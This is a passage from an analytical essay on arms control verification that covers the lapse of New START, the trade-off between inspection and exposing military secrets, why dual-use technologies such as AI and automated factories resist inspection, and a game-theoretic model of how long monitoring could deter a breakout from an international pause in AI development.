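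The inspectors did not count warheads in storage. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* explains that Cold War negotiators limited missiles, submarines and bombers and assigned a standard number of warheads to each, because neither side would easily have accepted a direct count. In 1997 the two governments agreed in principle to start counting stockpiles, but they never did. Perkovich puts each side's stockpile at roughly 4,000 warheads, so about 2,450 were outside the limit of 1,550. Each country could have loaded many of these onto missiles if the treaty collapsed.

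Both governments could accept this because each had enough well-hidden warheads at sea to retaliate. If a new treaty allowed only 300 deployed warheads and did not cover those in storage, the uncounted warheads would outnumber the permitted ones by eight to one. The former American negotiator Edward Ifft expects further cuts to need more intrusive techniques than New START did. This part of the nuclear record supports Wiesner most clearly.

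Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its information exchanges under the treaty but promised to stay within the limits. The United States then stopped sending most of its data. American officials later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Even 50 extra warheads would have been only 3% of the limit, so neither side had much reason for alarm.

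In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump rejected an extension and called for a better agreement. A few days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither country now has a right to inspect the other's bases, so each has to rely on its own monitoring, which cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries.

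The limits seem to have roughly held for several years without inspectors. At this level of arms, Wiesner would have expected a lapse in inspection to be tolerable for a time. A lapse would be much harder to tolerate if each side had only 50 warheads, because 50 extra would double one side's force.

### Restraint with little checking

Some limits have lasted because governments had little wish to break them. Wan and colleagues give low verification scores to the Antarctic Treaty (17.35) and the Seabed Treaty (13.82), which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. Neither has led to a military crisis. A government gains little by secretly putting a missile on the seabed, because a fixed missile has few advantages over one in a submarine.

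Schelling thought both superpowers had probably kept to their informal pause in nuclear testing, except perhaps for the tests easiest to disguise. Small secret tests would not have changed the balance between two arsenals that already worked. But negotiators of a formal ban had recently learned of decoupling, a new way to hide an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Schelling expected similar surprises in other agreements. An inspection system that is good enough when governments sign a treaty may therefore become inadequate later.

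India and Pakistan are a more difficult case for Wiesner, because they are hostile neighbours with small nuclear arsenals and no inspectors. They exchange lists of civilian nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack them, but they have never agreed to limit their weapons, and both have been adding to them. They have avoided nuclear war through deterrence without a low agreed limit, by keeping forces that might survive an attack. Two other countries could do the same if they were willing to accept an arms race.

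In all these cases a cheat would gain little, either because the weapon is not very useful or because other weapons would still deter an attack. A peace between lightly armed powers that can build weapons quickly could be different. If a few thousand extra drones might win a war, each side would be strongly tempted to hide them.

### When production is fast

When production is fast, a hidden factory can be more dangerous than a hidden weapon. Suppose two countries can each make 8 million drones a year, the capacity Ukraine claims, and one of them hides 1% of its factories. Those factories make about 220 drones a day. A month of secret production would add less than 1% to the cheat's force if a treaty allowed each side a million drones, but 66% if it allowed 10,000.

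With small arsenals, inspectors would therefore have days or weeks to find a small factory that might look like a toy factory. Wiesner assumed that inspectors in a disarmed world would have plenty of time because missiles and bombs took long to build. If weapons are quick to build, inspectors may need the constant observation and fast reporting that he found so costly in the 1958 proposals. They would also need to watch civilian factories that could switch to making weapons.

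Two measurements would help settle whether a low limit on a particular technology would be safe. One is the smallest secret force that could disarm the other side or win a war quickly. Governments could estimate it through war games and by testing drones against their own shelters, submarines and air defences. The other is the largest force that a cheat could build before inspectors noticed. Two governments could measure this in a trial by hiding mock factories in an agreed region and letting each other's inspectors look for them. A real cheat would take more care over secrecy than the trial's organisers, so the trial would probably underestimate this force.

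In the drone example, suppose the trial shows that inspectors usually find a hidden plant within a month. The cheating country would have about 6,600 extra drones by then. If disarming the other side would take 100,000 drones, a limit of 10,000 each looks reasonably safe. If 5,000 would be enough, the two countries should either improve the inspections or allow each other a larger and better protected force.

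## What inspection reveals besides violations

Inspections that prove compliance may also expose secrets that help a rival plan a better attack. This is called the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who can find a hidden drone factory within a month, for example, will also see the legal factories, the power lines that feed them and the air defences around them.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the trade-off explains much of the world's arming. A state can remove the fear of secret cheating, which most theories blame, by letting the other side inspect anywhere, so something must stop states from allowing that.

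### One state arms and another watches

In the model, two states bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence. One may try to arm. The other, the monitor, either offers it a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an air strike, an invasion or a build-up of its own. The state that may arm decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If neither state has started a conflict, they face the same choices in the next period.

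The condition for a deal uses six quantities:

- *k* is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period.
- *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *δ* is the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now, and is slightly below 1.
- *G* is how much better off the arming state is with its new weapons than it would be if the monitor caught and punished it.
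- *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict.

A deal without inspectors is possible if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from one period of secret arming minus its cost. The left side is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. The state loses it if the monitor detects the attempt, but also if the attempt succeeds, because the state will then show off its new weapons to get a better bargain.

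If spies and satellites cannot make *τ* large enough, the arming state can raise it by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors may learn things that would help the monitor in a war. The monitor must then do at least as well under a deal as it would by attacking with this knowledge, and the arming state must do at least as well as it would by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

An invented example shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose permanent peace is worth 100 in total. A conflict now would leave the monitor with 50 and the arming state with 40, so peace saves 10. Once armed, the arming state could expect 90, which is 50 more than the 40 it would get from a conflict that punished its cheating. Let *k* be 1 and *δ* be 0.99. The last column of the table shows how far inspections could raise the monitor's conflict payoff above 50 before a deal becomes impossible.

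| Chance of arming in one period (*λ*) | Detection needed if inspections expose nothing else (*τ*) | Largest advantage inspections may give the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 33% | 6 |
| 20% | 87% | 1 |
| 25% | Impossible | None |

When states can arm faster, the deal needs more monitoring, as Coe and Vaynman point out. In this example, the deal can also tolerate less exposure, because a state that can arm quickly has less to lose by expelling the inspectors.

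States may also keep inspectors out when they have no cheating to hide. In the model, a state that everyone knows to be arming still stays closed, because openness would weaken it in a war.

### Whether speed alone can rule out a deal

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections exposed nothing except violations, a deal would always be possible, however fast a state could arm. With perfect monitoring, a deal would leave neither side worse off militarily than having no deal. If one side started to arm, the other would know at once and respond with the same delay as it would have without a deal. In the meantime, both sides would have saved the cost of arming.

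The last row of the table seems to contradict this, since at 25% no amount of detection is enough. The difference comes from the length of a period. Coe and Vaynman assume in their proofs that *k* and *λ* are arbitrarily small, so very little arming can happen before the monitor finds out and reacts. If production becomes ten times faster, the periods must be about ten times shorter for the result to hold.

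In the example, even perfect detection fails once the chance of arming within one period exceeds 22%. If a build-up takes 100 days on average, with the same chance of success every day and the other numbers unchanged, the monitor has to notice and react within about 25 days. If a build-up takes four days on average, the monitor has to do so within one day.

Their argument that a deal leaves nobody worse off has the same weakness. Without a deal, the monitoring side might already be building weapons or preparing to strike. Under a deal it has agreed to do neither, so a side that cheats gains a head start equal to the time the monitor takes to notice and act. This head start matters most when weapons can be produced quickly.

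Imperfect detection weakens the result less than late detection does. In the model, detection doesn't have to be certain, because the deal gives the arming state something to lose. But the model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a few would not change their conclusions, although many would make a deal harder to sustain. Fast production adds to this problem because it requires more frequent checks. If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, monthly checks will produce one about every 83 years, while hourly checks will produce nearly nine a year.

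So the result is best understood as a claim about inspectors and governments that can keep pace with the factories. It shows that fast production does not by itself make a deal impossible, but leaves open whether real inspectors would be fast enough.

In the basic model only one state arms, whereas equal powers would both arm and inspect each other. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and get similar results, except that the deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either side. Even if a country with few secrets opens itself completely, the agreement fails if its rival has too much to hide.

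### Saddam Hussein's palaces

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest case of a state that obstructed inspectors while having little to hide. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once the United Nations lifted sanctions.

The United States was meanwhile trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had to search his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Inspectors also needed to question the staff of the Special Security Office, whose job was both to conceal the weapons programmes and to guard Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people planning a coup.

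Coe and Vaynman rely here on research by Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost only at places connected with Saddam's safety. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the war if inspections had posed no such danger to Saddam. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because Washington already wanted him gone and might have found another reason to invade. But the case shows that a government can misread a refusal to be inspected, and that the danger of inspection depends on the inspecting side's aims as well as on what the site contains.

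### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspectors and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that any spy could watch. Governments accepted that they might miss a small excess in tonnage. Germany later exploited this by building the *Bismarck* a fifth too heavy, but this gave it only one oversized ship.

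Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors might still have enforced a limit. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought intrusive supervision of Germany had worked, though it missed the work that German engineers and pilots did abroad. Yet Britain resisted inspections of its own forces because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it would have doubted Britain's promise to help against a German attack. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

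Britain's fear is relevant to a low-armament peace because a state with few weapons may want to hide how few it has.

In the conference transcripts and internal papers they read, Coe and Vaynman found little support for the alternative explanation that governments limited ships because they considered them offensive weapons.

The superpowers understood the trade-off from the start. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA said that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviets rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either.

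In 1972 the same two governments signed the SALT I agreements without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making this possible. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) needed inspectors because a mobile launcher can be driven away at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in factories working on stealth aircraft and advanced radar. Some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA suggested having no inspections.

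The two sides settled on a much narrower inspection. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had the same first stage, so American inspectors at the gate used an X-ray scanner to measure the second stage inside its canister. They could therefore identify a banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

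New equipment only partly explains the agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had also decided that the generals were mainly hiding disorganisation. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wrote that their resistance to inspection was basically "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". This makes the treaty harder to use as a test of the model. The Soviets may have signed because they had found inspections less dangerous, or because leaders who already wanted a treaty stopped listening to people who warned about inspections.

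Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Quarrels and ambitions also contributed to that spending, so the trade-off did not cause all of it. But the cases are good evidence that inspection can be politically impossible even when it is technically easy.

### Twenty-four technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which weapons this problem affects most. They rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, as high or low on two dimensions.

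Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely at technologies whose military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

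A technology's integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Long-range rockets have a few important uses, while ships have hundreds. An inspector who visits a place where people use a widely integrated technology will probably see many things unrelated to the treaty.

Some technologies changed position over time, so the study has 29 cases. The four combinations are:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
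|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | Few obstacles to a deal. Two cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspectors may see too much. Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | Cheating is hard to detect. Six cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | Both problems at once. Five cases, including drones, cyber weapons and space systems |

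Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". States have reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in it. Elsewhere, they have usually found a way around the difficulty. They let inspectors into nuclear plants because such plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. For warships, they relied on spies. When they limited tanks and aircraft in Europe in 1990, they restricted where and when inspectors could go.

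The study attributes SALT I mainly to missiles becoming easier to recognise, rather than to better satellites. In 1964, the superpowers' missile and space programmes still shared rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the superpowers were putting their missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like space launch pads. Satellites improved at about the same time, so the two explanations are hard to separate in this case.

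Space systems give stronger evidence because they changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites did a few simple jobs, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspection. By the late 1970s spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair them, which meant they could also wreck them. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all failed. The Soviets wanted to include the American space shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress in a report that inspectors who could check a ban would also learn too much about American satellites.

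The same governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987, so bad relations cannot fully explain their failure to agree on satellites. The technology probably also contributed.

The dead zone is less well supported as a general law, because the authors rated the technologies themselves and studied only five cases. One of the five is biotechnology, which is covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. The authors count this case in favour of their theory because the treaty's members have no way to verify compliance. That is fair if the theory is about which agreements can have inspectors, but it doesn't show that agreements in the dead zone are impossible.

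Efforts to add inspectors to the convention met the expected opposition. American drug companies lobbied against inspections in the 1990s to protect trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet germ programme which found that the American government also opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biological defence work. By then it knew that the Soviets had been cheating on an enormous scale.

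### AI and automated factories on the grid

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones and differ only in their code, if at all, and both armies and companies to use AI for almost everything. They conclude that controls on military AI will face insurmountable problems, and suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead of what they own. The drawback is that other states can respond to a violation only after it has done harm.

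Vaynman and Volpe's judgement applies best to a treaty that allows civilian AI and forbids military AI. Under a limit on all large-scale computing, like the one in the MIRI draft, inspectors would not need to know what a model is for. By the study's criteria, such a limit would probably remove much of the problem of telling military from civilian use. Inspectors would probably still see things besides violations, but states have often managed that problem. This is an inference from the study's grid that Vaynman and Volpe do not make.

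Inspectors in an AI data centre could still see a great deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists trained models, algorithms and users' data among the industry's secrets. A Soviet inspector who glimpsed an American radar would still have needed years to build one, but someone who copies a trained model has the finished product. The case for verified limits therefore depends heavily on methods for checking AI computing without exposing its contents.

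The study excludes automated factories because it leaves out components and means of production, which are not weapons. The authors say most of the excluded technologies would count as both hard to distinguish and widely integrated. They add that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of past agreements proves little.

A general-purpose robot factory would almost certainly fall in the dead zone by their criteria, because it could switch from making cars to making drones without looking any different, and much of the economy would depend on factories like it. Specialised plants might be easier to inspect, as long as general-purpose ones could not do the same work.

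Inspecting factories could also be a greater security risk than inspecting missiles was. If two countries have few weapons, each deters the other partly by its ability to build more. An attacker could then use a list of factories, with their suppliers and power lines, to choose targets. During the Cold War, a superpower could show inspectors its missile bases without telling them where its submarines were. A country that relies mainly on its factories for protection has no similar hidden force if inspectors have to visit all of them.

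Wiesner hoped that states would accept more inspection as they disarmed, and a Soviet proposal of 1959 reflected the same hope. Fast weapons production weakens that hope, because states would still have factories to protect after giving up their last missiles.

### Political upheaval

The trade-off seems to depend on domestic politics as well as technology. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval inside one country, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes arms control more likely because it makes the other country less sure what to expect. She has catalogued about 225 agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

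Upheaval can lead to an agreement in two ways, which Vaynman calls hedging and risking. In hedging, states that used to trust each other informally may become less confident and put their understanding in writing, with a modest exchange of information. In risking, states that were sure their rival would cheat may begin to think that it might not, and take a chance on a treaty with intrusive inspection.

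An example with invented numbers shows why doubt about a rival might strengthen the case for intrusive inspection. Suppose an agreement without inspectors gives a government a gain of 10 if its rival means to comply, but a loss of 20 if the rival means to cheat. Inspection has drawbacks of its own, so it reduces the gain to 6, but it also reduces the loss to 4. A government that thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat should sign neither version. At 50%, the inspected version is worth 1 on average, while the other loses 5. At 10%, the version without inspectors is better, by 7 to 5. Intrusive inspection is therefore most useful to a government that is unsure whether its rival will cheat.

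The INF Treaty fits this pattern. According to Vaynman, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel in September 1987 and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to judge what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. The two leaders signed the treaty three months later.

This partly answers Gray's paradox, since there may be a time between hostility and friendship when neither side knows what the other wants. But upheaval can also end agreements. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s after political changes of their own. If an agreement on automated factories collapsed in the same way, each side would keep what its inspectors had learned.

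### Making inspection safer

A third party could inspect both sides and report only whether they had complied. This would remove the trade-off if each government believed that the third party would report cheating and that the rival had not planted spies in it. The CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq makes the second hard to believe. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the inspection body would pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. This removes the fear that the inspectors are covering something up, but each power would learn whatever the inspectors had seen of the other.

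Governments can also arrange their buildings so that inspections reveal less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest AI data centres. Automated factories could have separate sites too. However, factories gathered in a few known places are easier to bomb than ones scattered across the country, so an arrangement that makes inspection safer may also weaken deterrence.

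A more drastic method is to ban the civilian version as well. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that spies would not have needed to tell civilian lorries from military ones. But nobody wanted to give up lorries, whereas a ban on factories that can copy themselves without human workers might be easier to accept before anyone depends on them. Altmann gave the same reason for limiting weapons early.

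Better satellites and other ways of watching from outside would reduce the need for inspectors. Open societies are easier to watch from outside, so two of them should reach an agreement more easily than two closed ones. If only one side is open, as in the Cold War, it will want inspectors more than its rival does.

A government could measure the trade-off before it signs a treaty. It could send its own officers through one of its factories under the proposed rules, then give their notes to a team planning an attack on it. A second team would plan the same attack using only what a rival could learn from satellites and spies. Suppose the notes raise the estimated chance of destroying the factory from 30% to 32%, while the inspection raises the chance of finding a hidden production line from 40% to 90%. The trade-off would be mild. If the notes raised the chance of destroying the factory to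 70%, the rules would need changing. American engineers did part of this in the 1980s, when they built a full-scale site to test inspection equipment for the INF Treaty.

It is harder to tell why a rival refuses an inspection. One test is to offer a different check that would detect the same violation without exposing the suspected secret, as the X-ray scanner did. A state that is only protecting its secrets has good reason to accept, while one that is cheating will need another excuse to refuse. Iraq had reason to think that the inspectors it refused to let into its palaces were spies. Its refusal would have been stronger evidence of hidden weapons if it had rejected every possible way of checking the palaces, including one that kept American intelligence officers out.

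## Whether a violation can be answered in time

A government that catches its rival cheating still has to respond before the rival benefits from it. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a response would be too late. The government has to notice the breakout, decide what it means and act on it within this window.

The American official Fred Iklé argued in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that a state might cheat even if it expected the other side to find out, as long as it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (cited in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

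In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for RAND, Iklé had already sorted the possible reactions to a violation into a turn in world opinion against the violator, political responses by the injured country, and military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty. He expected little from world opinion, because its memory is short, and he thought sanctions would deter cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He doubted that the military measures would deter much, since a violator would gain if undetected and be no worse off than without a treaty if caught.

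Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to go further and arm so heavily that the cheat would end up worse off than if it had never signed. The injured country would have to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous competition, which he called a "double sacrifice". He doubted that governments would do it.

Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had built many institutions for dealing with violations. An American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's mind in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But states were often reluctant to punish cheating that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Two equal rivals would not have this problem, because each one's cheating would endanger the other.

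### Which violations need an answer

During the missile talks of the 1970s, the American government conceded in a 1978 report to the Senate that some violations might escape notice. But it said the United States would detect, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. *The Verification Issue*, another paper from the same conservative think tank, added that a treaty's supporters should consider whether Congress would be able and willing to respond.

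In 1989 the American government assessed how it could verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that it was negotiating with the Soviet Union. As Gan reports, the assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

These distinctions affected what the United States could agree to. A staff paper attached to Scowcroft (1989), *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, complained that the American position required the ability to detect virtually any cheating. Partly because of this requirement, the United States had proposed banning mobile missiles, since it could not count the Soviet ones reliably. Yet President Bush was asking Congress to pay for two types of American mobile missile, because they would be more likely to survive an attack. The paper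 suggested requiring instead the ability to detect cheating that gave the Soviets an important military advantage, and to detect it early enough for an effective military response. It admitted that the hardest part would be deciding how much cheating would give them such an advantage.

Judging the evidence can take much longer than collecting it. The two-year delay over the Krasnoyarsk radar did little harm, because a single radar could not win a war. But a government facing a breakout that might succeed within months could not safely wait that long.

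### A price for deterrence

In November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how much monitoring a pause in AI development would need under agreements like Plan A. In his main example, one country is six months behind the other and has less computing power. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development.

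Gan assigns a value of 1 to each country's survival and a further 4 to control of the technology, which the two countries share equally unless one succeeds in a breakout. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value depends on how many countries are developing AI.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
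|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by developing AI whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

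Monitoring can change this. If a country discovers the other's breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is *p*, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Breaking out is no better than complying once *p* reaches about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would usually fail to discover it in time.

In the model, inspectors discover a breakout at a random time. If they make *m* discoveries a month on average and the response window is *w* months, their chance of finding the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. At that minimum, with a 12-month window, *m* is about 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

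Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under the agreement than in a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, which limits *m* to 0.0556 discoveries a month, or an average wait of 18 months. At that rate, the inspectors need a window of 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of discovering a breakout. Gan calls this the critical window. If the real window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country worse off than in a race.

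This partly answers Iklé. The response in the model only restores the race that would have happened anyway, but it can still deter because the cheat loses an agreement worth 2.5. It works only if the potential cheat values the agreement. If pausing together were worth 1.5 instead of 2.5, inspectors would need a 77% chance of success. If Iklé's harsher punishment left the cheat with nothing instead of 1.0, a 22% chance would be enough, and the critical window would fall to about four and a half months. These variations are not Gan's, but they follow from his equations.

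Deterring a breakout also costs much less than being able to stop one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% with a 12-month window would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. In the model, the agreement therefore offers little protection against a reckless or overconfident leader.

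### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's main example starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. About 81% of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered. As it gets closer, there is less left to learn from the leader, so it has to rely on its own slower research.

Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips to serve their customers. Gan assumes that the stock of computing power doubles every six months and that research needs four times as much computing to go twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The capability gap between them stays the same during the pause, but the later a breakout begins, the more chips it can use and the faster it closes the gap.

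| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection that still deters (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Cooperation ends in the main example at month 18.9, when the window falls below the critical 6.89 months. Gan describes agreements as having a clock. Plan A's pause is supposed to last much longer, five years.

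A detection standard that is good enough when governments sign an agreement can later become too slow. Suppose inspectors take ten months to find a secret programme. The leader can still respond in time to a programme that starts on the first day of the agreement, but if it starts a year later, the follower will have overtaken the leader before the inspectors find it.

### Less time for near equals

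The window is shorter when the two countries are more alike. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and can progress as fast on its own, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than either country will pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the agreement could begin, but the agreement would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

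When the countries are equal in capability as well, either of them takes the lead as soon as it cheats. No amount of monitoring could deter a breakout if any lead at all were decisive. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be. He measures this by the progress that an unrestrained project would make in its first *L* months. If a secret project starts *d* months into the pause, it needs this many months to make the same progress:

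*w* = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(*L*/12) − 1) / 2^(*d*/12)]

| Lead that would be decisive (*L*) | Window at the start | Window after 12 months | When cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.26 months | It cannot begin |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.08 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.02 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.24 months | Month 22.8 |

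An agreement between equals therefore depends heavily on how large a lead in AI a country needs before it can dominate its rival, which nobody knows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it might need to be many steps ahead. If they are right, the rival has a long time to respond to a violation, and the agreement is easier to keep. A government that expects even a small lead to be decisive has more reason to want an agreement, but the agreement is harder to sustain.

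Expectations about who would win a race also matter. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the technology if both race. If the leader would get 55% instead, cooperation ends at month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9. The follower then gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to break it.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan's results come from a single working paper, and he says that no evidence guides the values he uses for survival and control, so his dates are illustrative. His finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from freezing what each country's AI can do while letting the means of improving it grow. It also holds under many changes to his assumptions. If unrestrained AI development took 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists, cooperation in the main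 example would end at month 19.1 instead of 18.9.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the follower gains something important by overtaking the frozen leader. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't respond until the 36 months are over, the follower takes the lead. But it then has nobody to learn from, and the original leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout is a threat only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps because the follower could use its better AI in a war before the leader caught up. This is less reassuring for equal rivals, because the one that cheats is just as able as the other to stay ahead.

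Gan also counts the cost of inspectors and equipment but not the danger that inspections expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman thought was the main obstacle to arms control. Gan's model can include this danger as a fixed loss for each country that admits inspectors. If the loss is 0.5, the most each country will spend on monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The critical window rises from 6.89 months to about 10.3, and cooperation ends before month six. Nobody has measured the true loss for AI, which could be larger or smaller than 0.5.

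In the model, every violation discovered is also real, and both governments accept the finding. In practice the accused government will probably deny it. Roberts recalls that many of America's allies did not believe the Reagan administration's claims that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Two rivals can act without convincing anyone else, but a government that starts a race on false evidence destroys an agreement that was working.

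### When the threat to respond is hard to believe

In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it has good reason to carry out its threat to race. But if the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeded about 53%, with his other numbers unchanged, waiting would be the better choice. A cheat could then expect its rival to wait, and monitoring would not deter cheating.

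Gan built his model on a more dangerous scenario, in which a race between the two countries leads to catastrophe 80% of the time and a full 36-month pause reduces the risk to 2.3%. With these risks in the game, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible. By month 10.4 the window has become too short, so cooperation is possible for only about four months.

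Making AI less dangerous doesn't necessarily make cooperation last. In a milder version, where a race leads to catastrophe 28% of the time, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little that both countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Even if monitoring costs half as much, cooperation ends at month 5.3.

People who fear AI most therefore have the strongest reason to want a pause, but they cannot easily threaten to abandon it. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by relying on threats of sanctions, sabotage or force instead of a race, but an attack on a data centre could start a war. A government might also decide, as Iklé feared, that its other dealings with the cheat matter more than punishing a violation it can no longer undo.

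The threat to respond to a violation is easier to believe when the agreement limits ordinary weapons. Matching a rival's 100,000 drones is expensive and may worsen a crisis, but the drones are unlikely to destroy the country that builds them. A country that has found its rival arming in secret would probably be more afraid of going without the drones than of building them.

### Making the window longer

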